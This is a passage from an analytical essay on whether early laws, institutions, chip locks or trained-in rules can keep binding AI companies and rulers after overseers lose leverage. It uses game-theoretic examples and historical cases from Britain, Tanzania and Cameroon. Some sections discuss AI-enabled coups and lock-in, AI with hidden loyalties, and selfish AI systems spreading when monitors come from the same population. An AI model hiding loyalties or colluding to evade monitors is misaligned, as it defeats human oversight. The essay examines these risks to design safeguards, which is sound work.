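Better algorithms are almost impossible to reverse because people can't unlearn them. Estimates of the speed of progress vary widely. According to Barnett, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. At the slow rate, the requirement would fall below the 10²⁴ ban in a little over four years, and below 10²², where monitoring stops, in more than eight. At the fast rate, it would fall below the ban in about one year and below the monitoring threshold in just over two. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would have to monitor more and smaller clusters each time. The approach would fail if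 a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

This process may be further along than outsiders thought. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

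Some readers took this as very bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring computation. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread, backslashN (2026) worried that unmonitored clusters might already be close to dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have needed more computation, and that the outcome depends on how much the dangerous capabilities require. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause couldn't last as long. That conclusion seems about right. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts at a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a treaty would still have some margin, although the margin already lost can't be recovered.

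A government could reverse the spread of chips by buying back or seizing stray ones, but the cost rises with every shipment. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, though smuggling and legal sales are spreading chips more widely. The absolute number of untracked chips matters, however small their share of the total. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters training one model together, with no loss from coordination, would need 18 days. Barnett adds that states that expect a ban may stockpile chips, which could make the ban harder to enforce.

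Refusal of verification is reversible because it is a decision. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks today's leaders would probably refuse similar inspections for AI, but might accept them if they saw no other way to avoid a catastrophic race. However, eight of the other fourteen pathways could cause a refusal or make its effects worse. A government can change its mind about inspectors in a day, but its earlier refusal can have irreversible effects. If it has kept inspectors out for five years while chips spread, they will have little chance of finding all the chips.

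### What the ratings mean for principals

Barnett asks whether governments could stop anyone, anywhere, from training dangerous AI. Constraining one company or one president is easier, and some of the pathways would help overseers do it. Published algorithms, widely available chips and released models make AI harder to contain, but they also give courts, legislatures and rival companies more of the capabilities that the leading principal has. Much of what Barnett fears would therefore narrow the capability gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that neither concentrated nor widespread AI is necessarily safe, but the danger from a narrower gap is different from the one in the closing-window argument.

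Developing a dangerous model is an exception, because it can strengthen a single principal. Suppose Congress orders a company to destroy a model it has used illegally. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and notes that a developer could extract weights from its own secure hardware much more easily than a thief could. Congress could never be sure that the company had obeyed. But the company would still need a lot of chips and electricity to run thousands of copies of the hidden model, and those are much harder to hide. The overseers would lose the power to enforce this order but keep some of their other power over the company.

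Barnett rates AI companies' political influence as reversible, which weakens the closing-window argument when the principal is a company. Barnett doesn't explain the rating, but it is plausible because the companies' influence depends largely on money and public opinion. The 2026 midterms showed how little the money can achieve when the public is hostile. Governments have also broken up monopolies at the height of their power.

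There are two reasons not to rely too much on this rating. First, Barnett expects companies' influence and society's dependence on AI to increase each other, and dependence is difficult to reverse. A company can lobby for its systems to run more public services, and then warn that any new rule would put those services at risk. Companies might also use their AI to win public support. Barnett cites one AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. Second, even a few years of influence can do permanent damage if it delays a law until after something irreversible has happened.

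### How AI could make political power last

Even rulers who refused to give up power have eventually lost it. Finnveden and colleagues list four causes: foreign powers intervene, rulers grow old and die, new technologies and ways of living favour new values, and people inside the state rebel. They argue that foreign intervention would stop mattering if the world were highly unified, for example under a world government, and that AGI could remove the other three causes, at least for a regime that already dominated its rivals. They define AGI as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, so their argument doesn't assume superintelligence.

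If AI systems that share the regime's goals replace soldiers and police, nobody in the security forces will defect to a rebellion. These systems also don't age, and a regime that keeps copies in many places can replace any that an accident or saboteur destroys.

Copies can also preserve goals. Today a ruler can leave written instructions, but successors have to interpret them and may not want to follow them. A regime with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that understands what its founders wanted. If it kept five copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a given year, the chance of three or more being corrupted in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000. As long as most copies are sound, they can outvote and replace the corrupted ones.

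Digital error correction protects goals from faulty hardware, but not from an AI that works perfectly and changes its mind after learning something new. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The regime could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For important decisions, it could start up an unused copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask what to do. It could also forbid research in philosophy, or even halt technological progress, so that the AI never met a situation its founders hadn't considered. They think it more likely than not that such precautions could let an institution practically eliminate internal drift.

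The regime would also need to watch the people it didn't trust. In 2022, it cost roughly $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain uses, so having one AI watch each citizen around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 per citizen per year. Prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, which would bring that cost down to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think a secure regime could manage with much less surveillance than this.

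A regime doesn't need all these technologies at the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. If each stage carries a 10 percent chance of failure, the government has a 59 percent chance of surviving five stages, or 310 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the chance of failure starts at 10 percent and halves with each stage, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. To last indefinitely, a government has to keep lowering its chance of failure. If it can, the point of no return comes during the first stage, when its hold on power still looks temporary.

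### Doubts about lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues assume much of what a sceptic would dispute. They argue that an institution could last for millions of years if it already had uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers had agreed to set it up and arm it. A president who automates one country's army is in a much weaker position, because other states still exist. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because foreign armies defeated it. Automating the army would not remove that danger, though a country that was much easier to defend than to attack might survive without dominating anyone.

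A temporary lead can bring permanent gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Russia, which grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and is still powerful because of the land it took. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a country or company could gain lasting power in the same way by taking resources in space. But Russia's gains outlasted the rule of the tsars who made them, which ended in 1917.

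Ending ageing would not by itself keep dictators in power much longer. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only four more years. This suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons. But if obedient AI prevented coups and uprisings, death would become one of the main ways left for a ruler to lose power, so longer lives would matter more.

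Obedience doesn't solve the problem of succession either. An AI that does whatever its principal wants has nobody to obey once that person dies, unless they have named an heir or given it permanent goals. Heirs often want something different. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Obedient AI might therefore keep a ruler in power for life, but a regime lasting centuries would need AI with fixed goals of its own. Rule for life may be long enough for the closing-window argument, since most of the people who had hoped to restrain the ruler would die first.

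Identical copies also have identical weaknesses. The odds in the five-copy example are so good only because the copies fail independently. An argument or a software flaw that corrupts one copy may corrupt them all. Finnveden and colleagues say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need, because a hack could do worldwide damage if power were centralised enough. But someone who hacked an obedient army would become its new principal, so control would pass to the hacker rather than return to courts or voters.

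*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. Its reasons are that these states depend on loyalty, which an autonomous AI can only simulate, and that automation will leave them with many redundant and disaffected citizens. The first is a reason to doubt that anyone can build obedient AI, so it doesn't apply once someone has. Citizens would be angry either way, but strikes and riots achieve less against a government that doesn't need their work or the consent of human soldiers.

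Hardly any political order has lasted, which is another reason for doubt. Forethought answers that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. The comparison shows that constant change can end, though not that it will end soon or under one ruler. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in is feasible, say little about how likely it is, and concede that they can't rule out every source of drift. Step 3 of the closing-window argument is therefore credible if a principal has already defeated every rival, but much less convincing for a company inside a working state or a head of government with powerful neighbours.

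### Precedents and slow institutions

Opportunities can also close without anyone seizing power. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think those norms could affect how many drones militaries build later. They also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement had stayed in force, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years.

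The closing-window argument is based on delays in replacing leaders as well as the years it takes to build treaties and institutions. Politicians and chief executives typically serve for years, and replacing them can take months or longer. If AI progress suddenly sped up, the people in office at the time would make most of the important decisions, with whatever knowledge they already had. Voters who wanted more careful leaders would have to elect them beforehand.

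These points support only the weak version of the argument, that early constraints are easier to impose and more likely to bind. States can replace a precedent, though they may have to compensate those who rely on it. A regulator that opens five years late has missed five years of oversight, but it can still start work. Delay gradually makes constraints harder to impose, but it never leaves overseers powerless.

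Slow institutions make an existing deadline more urgent. If Congress will keep its leverage over AI companies for six more years, and a new regulator takes four years to build, Congress has to start within two. But the deadline here exists only because Congress would lose its leverage. Otherwise, the four-year delay would just mean that the regulator arrived four years after Congress decided to create it.

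### Passing the point without noticing

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could by itself set off the development of catastrophically dangerous AI. Before training a model, its developer also doesn't know what it will be able to do.

The recent news about training computation shows how little outsiders can see. Anthropic knew that a 10²⁶ threshold didn't cover most of its own leading models, but until McCandlish's statement, a legislator could reasonably have believed that it covered nearly all leading models. AI companies usually keep such figures secret from their competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a competitive downside.

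Companies have begun to propose better measures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. They would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in response, but pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone could therefore miss progress made at that stage.

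Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Outside evaluators would check the figures.

All these measures describe what happens inside AI companies, so overseers could use them to see that the capability gap was growing, but not how much leverage they had left. To measure that leverage, a government could record how long its agencies would need to replace an AI supplier, which the president's order in February put at up to six months for the military. It could also count how many steps in carrying out an order still need a person's agreement, and compare its largest possible fine with each company's revenue every year. It wouldn't need any company's permission for the first two, and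 for companies listed on the stock market the third requires only their published accounts.

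## Why an early rule would still bind later

Step 4 of the closing-window argument depends on the assumption that an early constraint outlasts the leverage that produced it. But an overseer too weak to punish a company for breaking a new law can't punish it for breaking an old one either, so something else has to keep the old law in force.

The difficulty of binding a powerful actor by law is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that law cannot bind a sovereign, because anyone who can make and repeal laws can repeal the troublesome ones. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, raises a similar objection to modern scholars of constitutions, who often credit institutions such as independent courts with making a country keep its promises. People strong enough to break a promise, Levinson argues, may also be strong enough to get rid of the institution that guards it. In 1801,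 for example, America's outgoing Federalist party tried to keep some power through the courts. Acting before they left office did the Federalists little good, because the new Republican Congress repealed their Judiciary Act, began impeaching their judges and intimidated the Supreme Court.

### The penalty test

A principal that cares only about gains and losses obeys a rule while its gain from breaking the rule is smaller than the chance of a penalty times the size of the penalty. For a penalty of 50, the test gives:

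| Situation | Gain from breaking the rule | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers have leverage | 10 | 80% | 40 | yes |
| Overseers have lost most of it | 10 | 10% | 5 | no |
| An early act has kept the chance at 50% | 10 | 50% | 25 | yes |
| The same, but the gain has grown | 30 | 50% | 25 | no |

The rule in the second row fails whether the overseers passed it last week or twenty years ago. Acting early matters only if it changes one of these quantities later. The last row shows that holding the chance of a penalty steady may not be enough, because better AI can also make the forbidden act more profitable.

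A principal may also have to use resources to break a rule, for instance to rebuild a machine designed to prevent the breach. If the rebuilding takes resources worth 12 and the breach brings a gain of 10, the principal ends up worse off even if nobody punishes the breach.

People don't always calculate like this. Levinson notes that an old arrangement can become so familiar that nobody thinks of it as a constraint or even as a choice. A chief executive who has filed safety reports for ten years may keep filing them out of habit. But habit is weakest when the stakes are high, and a successor may not share it, so the argument can't rely on habit to make the rule binding.

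An early act could have lasting force in four ways. It could slow or prevent the growth of the capability gap, keep the principal dependent on other people, create shared expectations that let many weak parties act together, or build enforcement into machines.

### Slowing the growth of the gap

If a limit on AI development keeps the gap small, the overseers stay strong enough to enforce that limit and their other rules. Suppose that without a limit, the chance of a penalty starts at 80 percent and falls by 10 percentage points a year. The rule with a gain of 10 needs a chance above 20 percent, so it fails after six years. If an early limit on training halves the rate of decline, the rule lasts twelve years.

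But the limit has to hold too, and a principal has more to gain by breaking it, because doing so gives the principal power to break the other rules. If that gain is 30, the limit holds only while the chance of a penalty is above 60 percent, and it fails after four years. The chance then falls at its old rate and reaches 20 percent four years later, so the limit has added two years instead of six. To last indefinitely, the limit would have to stop the decline before the chance reached 60 percent. It would also have to cover the principal's rivals, or a government might restrain its own companies only to face a stronger foreign one.

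Some early acts need no later enforcement because the principal can't undo them. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their systems' capabilities with several independent parties. Once five institutions have copies of a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, so irreversibility can help the overseers. But the copies go out of date, and a duty to share the next model is an ordinary rule that the developer could break.

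Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also advise governments not to centralise AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. A decision not to centralise might last longer, because a leader who later wanted a single national project would have to take over companies with their own money, staff and models, which a leader who inherited such a project would not need to do.

### Votes that outlasted a threat of revolution

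In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain how a group can turn temporary strength into lasting political power. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most periods the poor would lose too much by revolting, but occasionally they can credibly threaten to do so. The elite can respond by giving them money or the vote. The poor know that the money will stop when the threat passes. The vote lets them set taxes, so it commits the elite to continued payments.

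Suppose the payments are worth 10 a year to the poor, a revolution is worth 50 in total, and a unit next year is worth 0.9 today. Payments every year are worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Payments only in years with a threat are worth 10 + 90q, where q is the chance of a threat in any later year. If q is 10 percent, they are worth 19, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If q is 60 percent, they are worth 64, and the poor will settle for money. (The example relies only on the general logic of the paper, to which Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) circulated a correction.)

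Surprisingly, a group that can often threaten the elite has less need of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it. An overseer about to lose its leverage for good is the extreme case, with q at zero. It should be even less willing than the British poor to accept a favour in place of a lasting share of power.

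Britain fits the model well. The Reform Act of 1832 followed years of riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that its purpose was to prevent the necessity of revolution. After more riots in 1866, a second act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. A third doubled the electorate in 1884. The new voters kept the vote after the threats had passed.

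However, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can never take the vote back. They argue in a footnote that it is relatively hard to exclude people once political parties have formed. But their own account of France includes a reversal. The Second Republic introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup the following year. Levinson asks why the poor would be strong enough to defend democracy against the elite if they are too weak to keep a stream of payments coming.

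Levinson suggests several reasons an early rule might still bind later. People invest in learning to work within an institution, and would lose that investment if it disappeared. An institution can also create its own defenders, as when newly enfranchised people vote to keep the franchise. The proposed FRONTIER Act might do this on a small scale, because its licensed verifiers would earn their living from inspecting AI companies and so would lobby against repeal. Opponents may also cooperate now to preserve cooperation later. Suppose working with others is worth 2 a year to a principal from next year onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future cooperation is worth 0.9 × 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 18 today, and the principal won't give it up for a one-time gain of 10. If AI cuts the value of working with others to 1 a year, future cooperation is worth only 9, and the principal will take the one-time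 gain instead.

All these answers assume that the stronger party still depends on the weaker one. Britain's elite needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers even in years when nobody was threatening a revolution, so the poor kept some leverage. The closing-window argument concerns a future in which that everyday dependence disappears as well. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives overseers a good reason to seek institutions early, but it doesn't show that those institutions would survive such a change.

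### Officials who fear the next government

For a head of government, the most relevant form of dependence is on officials. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model a ruler who wants to break the law, for example by having peaceful protesters shot, but needs police and soldiers to do it. The officials know that the ruler may lose power and that a later government may prosecute or dismiss them. Courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after military rule ended. If fear of punishment makes officials carry out illegal orders half-heartedly, the ruler may do better with a legal policy that they carry out energetically.

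Each official's risk also depends on what the others do, because a ruler with active support is less likely to fall. Suppose an official gains 1 by carrying out an illegal order but loses 5 if the ruler then falls. Suppose also that the ruler's chance of falling drops linearly from 70 percent if nobody carries out the order to 10 percent if everybody does. An official who expects general refusal faces an expected loss of 3.5, which exceeds the gain of 1, and so refuses, while one who expects general obedience faces an expected loss of only 0.5 and obeys. The same law and punishments can therefore lead to either outcome. Dragu and Polborn conclude that widely known human-rights laws may help because officials can use them to predict what their colleagues are likely to do, and that this effect can matter more than the punishments.

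Suppose that obedient AI, which can't lose a career or go to prison, takes over part of the work. In this example, officials refuse only while the ruler's chance of falling is above 20 percent, which requires that less than about 83 percent of the work gets done. Once AI does more than that, each remaining official is better off obeying even if every other official refuses, so officials no longer act as a check on the ruler, even though people still hold about one job in six.

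The straight line is a simplification, because some jobs matter much more than others. If no weapon can fire without a human officer's agreement, the ruler needs those officers no matter how much of the army is automated. Overseers who can protect only a few human jobs should therefore choose the ones needed to carry out an illegal order.

The ruler will want to automate those jobs too, and the rule against doing so must pass the penalty test like any other. An early rule has an advantage here because replacing the officers takes time and requires help from many people, who can still refuse. If the law already forbids the replacement, and everyone knows it, they can recognise the order to install the new system as illegal. Without the law, they may think the system is a routine upgrade and discover its purpose only after the ruler no longer needs them. The rule fails if officials obey the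 order to automate, or if the legislature grants so many exceptions that the order no longer looks unusual.

A rule of this kind may also prevent a leader from ever planning to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that leaders might contemplate doing so only when they see a clear opportunity. A president might never seriously consider a coup if it first required dismissing thousands of protected officers, but could be tempted in a difficult moment after inheriting an automated army.

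### Many weak parties acting together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect a limit out of self-interest if enough citizens will turn against them for crossing it. Such a limit is self-enforcing because it does not need a court or army above the ruler to uphold it.

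Enforcing a rule against a ruler is difficult because the ruler rarely wrongs everyone at once. Suppose a ruler can stay in power with the support of either of two groups, and takes 4 units of property from one and gives 1 of them to the other. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and the property goes back to its owners, but resisting costs each group 1. Joint resistance would leave the injured group 3 better off and the favoured group 2 worse off, so the favoured group stays quiet unless it expects the injured group to defend it next time. OpenAI was in something like the favoured group's position when it made its deal with the Pentagon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

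Mittal and Weingast argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* that constitutions can solve this problem by providing focal points, which are prominent rules that people can use to predict which acts everybody will resist. Citizens disagree about so much that they are unlikely to coordinate spontaneously. It helps if the rule is clear and most people think they benefit from it. "No one person may command more than a tenth of the army's robots" would work better than "officials must use AI responsibly", because people can see at once when someone has broken it.

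The effect on the penalty test can be large. For example, 25 parties, such as suppliers, cities and unions, might each be able to inflict a loss of 2 on a principal, or 50 in total. If there is a 10 percent chance that they will act together, the expected penalty is 5, and a gain of 10 is worth taking. If an early and well-known rule raises that chance to 50 percent, without making any party stronger, the expected penalty is 25, and the principal obeys.

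But coordination can only combine the leverage the parties already have. If the principal becomes so independent that each party can inflict a loss of only 0.2, they can inflict 5 in total, which won't deter the principal even if they are certain to cooperate. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the theory to law in general. They think law can exist without a central enforcer if ordinary people punish offenders by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations. They mention research on medieval merchants, whose coalitions obtained protection for their people and property from rulers who were not subject to the rule of law. Those rulers wanted the merchants' trade, and a ruler who wanted nothing from anyone would have had no reason to give way.

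Weingast's theory therefore fails in the same extreme case as Acemoglu and Robinson's. If a ruler needs nobody's cooperation, citizens have nothing to withhold, even if they coordinate perfectly. Until then, though, coordination can keep a rule binding for years after any single overseer has become too weak to enforce it.

An early rule may work for longer among principals that have strong AI of their own. Suppose five countries start out equally strong, and one begins doubling its strength every six months while the others double theirs every nine. The leader is immediately stronger than any one of the others, but takes three years to match all four combined. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar hope that a broad consensus against coups, reached early, would let powerful actors keep each other in check. In this example, the weaker four would have to act within those three years, while the leader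 tried to buy one of them off, as the ruler did with the favoured group.

Levinson's work offers a reason to focus early on building institutions rather than writing individual rules. An institution that decides many questions gives those who lose one decision some hope of winning a later one, and if its members destroyed it, they would all have to negotiate a replacement. An AI company might accept an unwelcome decision from a regulator that also protects its trade secrets and keeps out reckless competitors, even though it would ignore an isolated ban. This works only while the company can't get the same benefits by itself and still expects to win some of the decisions.

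Mittal and Weingast add a related condition that politics must not threaten what powerful people value most, because otherwise they have reason to support a coup. In terms of the penalty test, low stakes reduce the gain from breaking the rules. A settlement that guaranteed AI companies their profits but denied them control of weapons might last longer than one that threatened to break them up. But such a settlement would do little to restrain someone who wanted power for its own sake.

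History gives only modest encouragement. Mittal and Weingast cite a finding that the median democracy lasts sixteen years, and Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, note that most national constitutions last less than two decades. If the risk of failure were the same every year, an arrangement with a median life of sixteen years would have about a 65 percent chance of lasting ten. Arrangements can fail because technology and other shocks change the relative power of groups, so that terms that once suited everyone no longer do. Mittal and Weingast propose continually adapting institutions through new laws. But overseers who have lost their leverage can't insist on new laws, so an early agreement would need to include a way of adapting that the principal can't block.

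### Enforcement built into machines

An early rule could also rely on machines that enforce it without anyone's cooperation. Suppose every advanced chip stopped working unless it received a new code each month, approved by two of three independent bodies. The chips would stop if the overseers did nothing, so even slow or divided overseers could enforce the rule.

For the rule to keep binding, the principal must remain unable to remove the lock, make chips without one, or force the bodies to approve the codes. Better AI threatens the first two conditions by making engineering cheaper. If the principal would gain 10 by breaking the rule, a lock that costs 12 to defeat protects it. If AI reduces that cost to 3, the principal comes out 7 ahead, and the rule needs an expected penalty of more than 7 to survive. The third condition is hardest to meet when the principal is a government, since it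 can arrest code holders living in its territory. Spreading the holders across several countries would help, provided that those countries could withstand pressure from the principal.

The rule could instead be trained into the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI that refuses illegal orders, and AI research systems that refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. Such a rule could be hard to remove, because a chief executive who wanted an unrestricted successor would need help from the AI systems that do most of the building, and they would refuse. The chief executive would have to find willing engineers or an older model without the rule. One unrestricted copy might be enough, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want security that holds against a company's own senior executives, and independent audits of models, training data and code.

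An AI that follows the law is only as good a check as the law itself, and a president with a compliant legislature can make a seizure of power legal. Dragu and Polborn avoid this problem in their model by defining legal limits as fundamental human rights, which a ruler can't change by passing a statute. Developers could train AI to respect such rights whatever the current statutes say, but the rights are general, and somebody has to decide what they mean in a given case. They would barely constrain a president who could make that decision himself, but if nobody could ever change the AI's interpretation, its mistakes would become permanent.

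Such a rule also requires governments to accept AI that may refuse their orders. If a government buys from another supplier instead, as the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic allows, the restrictions will bind everyone except the government they were meant to constrain. A legislature could prevent that by requiring the same limits in every AI system the government buys, but it would have to act while the executive still obeyed it.

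### Who enforces the rule

Mohseni grants that laws would protect people if they still bound AI after people had lost their leverage, but something has to enforce those laws. In Mohseni's view, the enforcer would be either another AI or a constraint inside the AI that the law is meant to restrain. If it is another AI, people's protection depends on how much that AI cares about them. A constraint inside the AI is a form of alignment. Either way, people would still have to trust the enforcer, and the law gives them no reason to.

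An obedient AI police force strong enough to stop any company or army would make the person who commanded it the most powerful principal. That person's promise to enforce the rules fairly would be no more credible than any other promise from someone nobody can punish.

Moving the question can still help, though Mohseni is right that it doesn't go away. Overseers can't choose a company's executives or a country's president, but they can choose an enforcer, and do so while they still have the leverage to reject a bad one. They can also give the enforcer much less power than the principal it restrains. A body that can withhold codes from chips, but has no chips or weapons of its own, can stop a principal without being able to replace it.

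Several enforcers are safer than one, but they also create more opportunities for obstruction. Suppose there are three, and the principal has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each. If all three must approve a dangerous project, the principal has only a 0.1 percent chance of capturing them all. But it has a 27 percent chance of capturing at least one, which could then hold up approval for the principal's competitors. Requiring two approvals out of three, as with the chip codes, is a compromise between these dangers.

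Mohseni's two possibilities are also exhaustive only when people in general have no leverage left. A company may have outgrown its regulator while rival companies and foreign governments can still hurt it. They could enforce a rule against the company, and others could enforce it against them. Hadfield and Weingast explain how such a chain of enforcement can end without a supreme enforcer, with each party punishing violations because it expects the others to do the same. This works only if the parties stay close enough in strength for their threats to matter, so it depends on an early act having kept the gap small.

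When overseers use AI as an enforcer, its origin matters. Mohseni models a population of AI systems in which some give a share of their resources to people and others keep everything and therefore grow faster. The selfish systems spread unless their expected loss, which is the chance of being caught times the fraction of resources then lost, is at least as large as the share the others give away. If that share is 20 percent, monitors catch 80 percent of selfish systems, and those caught lose half their resources, the expected loss is 40 percent and the selfish systems die out.

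But if the monitors come from the same population, some of them are selfish too and catch nobody. The selfish systems then take over once they make up more than half of the population (1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.4). If honest monitors catch only 50 percent of offenders, the tipping point falls to a fifth. The same reasoning should apply to AI with hidden loyalties to its principal, and a principal that supplies the monitors can choose which side of the tipping point the population starts on. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. A government that wants to check a leading AI company would therefore have to buy monitors from someone else, which requires a competitor that can build models good enough for the job.

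## Cases of powerful actors bound early, late or not at all

If the closing-window argument is right, history should contain many cases of others binding an actor while it was weak, and few of others binding one that was already strong. Dictators are a useful test because they have no court or police force above them, like a principal who has outgrown every overseer. Companies are a less severe test because they have a state above them, but AI companies have already tried to bind themselves in several ways, and some of those attempts have run long enough to judge.

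### Rulers who start out weak

After independence, Tanzania and Guinea had governments that looked alike, each with a founding president, a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and elections on schedule. In Tanzania, a chosen successor took over smoothly when Julius Nyerere retired in 1985, and the same party still governs. After Ahmed Sekou Toure of Guinea died in 1984, the army seized power, disbanded the party, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution.

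The political scientist Anne Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), argues that Tanzania and Guinea differed in how much power people other than the president had. Tanzania's constitution limited presidents to two terms and made the vice president the successor, and presidents rarely replaced their vice presidents. In Guinea, Sekou Toure left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty more than half the time, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. Parties and legislatures can't explain the difference, because between 1946 and 2008 autocrats had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent of the time. Even so, 44 percent of leadership changes in that period were not peaceful.

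Meng tests the idea with data on 46 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010, covering term limits, succession rules and cabinet appointments. According to Wescott's (2021) review of *Constraining Dictatorship*, the main finding is that rulers who are strong when they take power can govern as they like, while those whose rivals could overthrow them have to accept limits. Weak rulers who accepted limits were less likely to face coup attempts and stayed in office longer than those who didn't.

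Meng's *Accessing the State* models a weak ruler who will probably be stronger later, and who accepts limits to solve a commitment problem with powerful insiders. Suppose the ruler and the insiders divide a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods, and a rebellion destroys a tenth of it. Today the insiders have an 85 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler, so rebelling is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.53 to them. Next period their chance could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent, averaging 45 percent, so they expect to extract only about 0.41. Even if the ruler gives them the whole benefit today, they expect a total of about 1.41, so they do better to rebel.

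The ruler can prevent the rebellion by giving the insiders offices that keep their chance of winning from falling below 28 percent next period. Their average chance then rises to 59 percent, and they accept because the deal is worth 1.53 to them. The ruler can expect to keep 0.47, compared with 0.27 from fighting. If the insiders' chance could never exceed 50 percent, a rebellion would be worth at most 0.9 to them. The ruler could offer more than that from today's benefit alone, and would have no reason to share power.

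The model assumes that the ruler can't take the offices back. Meng argues that a vice president or defence minister gains resources and followers, and becomes someone others can rally around if the ruler breaks a promise. A rule that doesn't shift power in this way doesn't bind the ruler. Sekou Toure's constant reshuffling shows how a ruler can stop ministers from building a following. For anyone who wants to bind an AI company, the lesson is probably to ask for positions that come with resources, such as an auditor with its own staff and computing power, and to make the holders hard to replace.

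### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing weak rulers only with other weak rulers removes one obvious bias, but those who accepted limits may have differed in other ways. They may have had better organised parties or richer countries, either of which could prevent coups without term limits. Timing could also bias the comparison. Suppose every weak ruler has a 20 percent chance of falling each year whatever the rules, and those who survive three years then adopt a constitution with term limits. All the rulers with limits will have lasted at least three years and all the others will have fallen sooner, even though the limits had no effect. Using yearly data to compare rulers who have been in office equally long can correct for this, but not for unrecorded differences between them.

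Some of the limits also came later than they appear to. Nyerere had been in power for more than two decades when Tanzania adopted its two-term limit, a year before he retired. The limit hardly affected him, but it bound his successors, who were weaker than he was.

Cameroon, one of Meng's case studies, shows that a limit can bind one ruler but fail to bind the next. Its first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, made Paul Biya prime minister and then constitutional successor. After resigning in 1982, Ahidjo tried to keep control through the ruling party but lost to Biya, much as the theory predicts for a ruler who has given a rival power. In 2008, after Biya had been president for a quarter of a century, parliament abolished the term limit that would have barred him from running again. He won an eighth term in 2025.

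Meng's evidence supports the claim that weak actors accept limits more readily than strong ones. It provides less support for any conclusion about whether those limits last if the ruler later becomes much more powerful. It also concerns power-sharing among insiders. Tanzania's limits protected senior politicians from the president but gave ordinary citizens no way to remove the party, and a deal among an AI company's founders, investors and executives could leave the public in a similar position.

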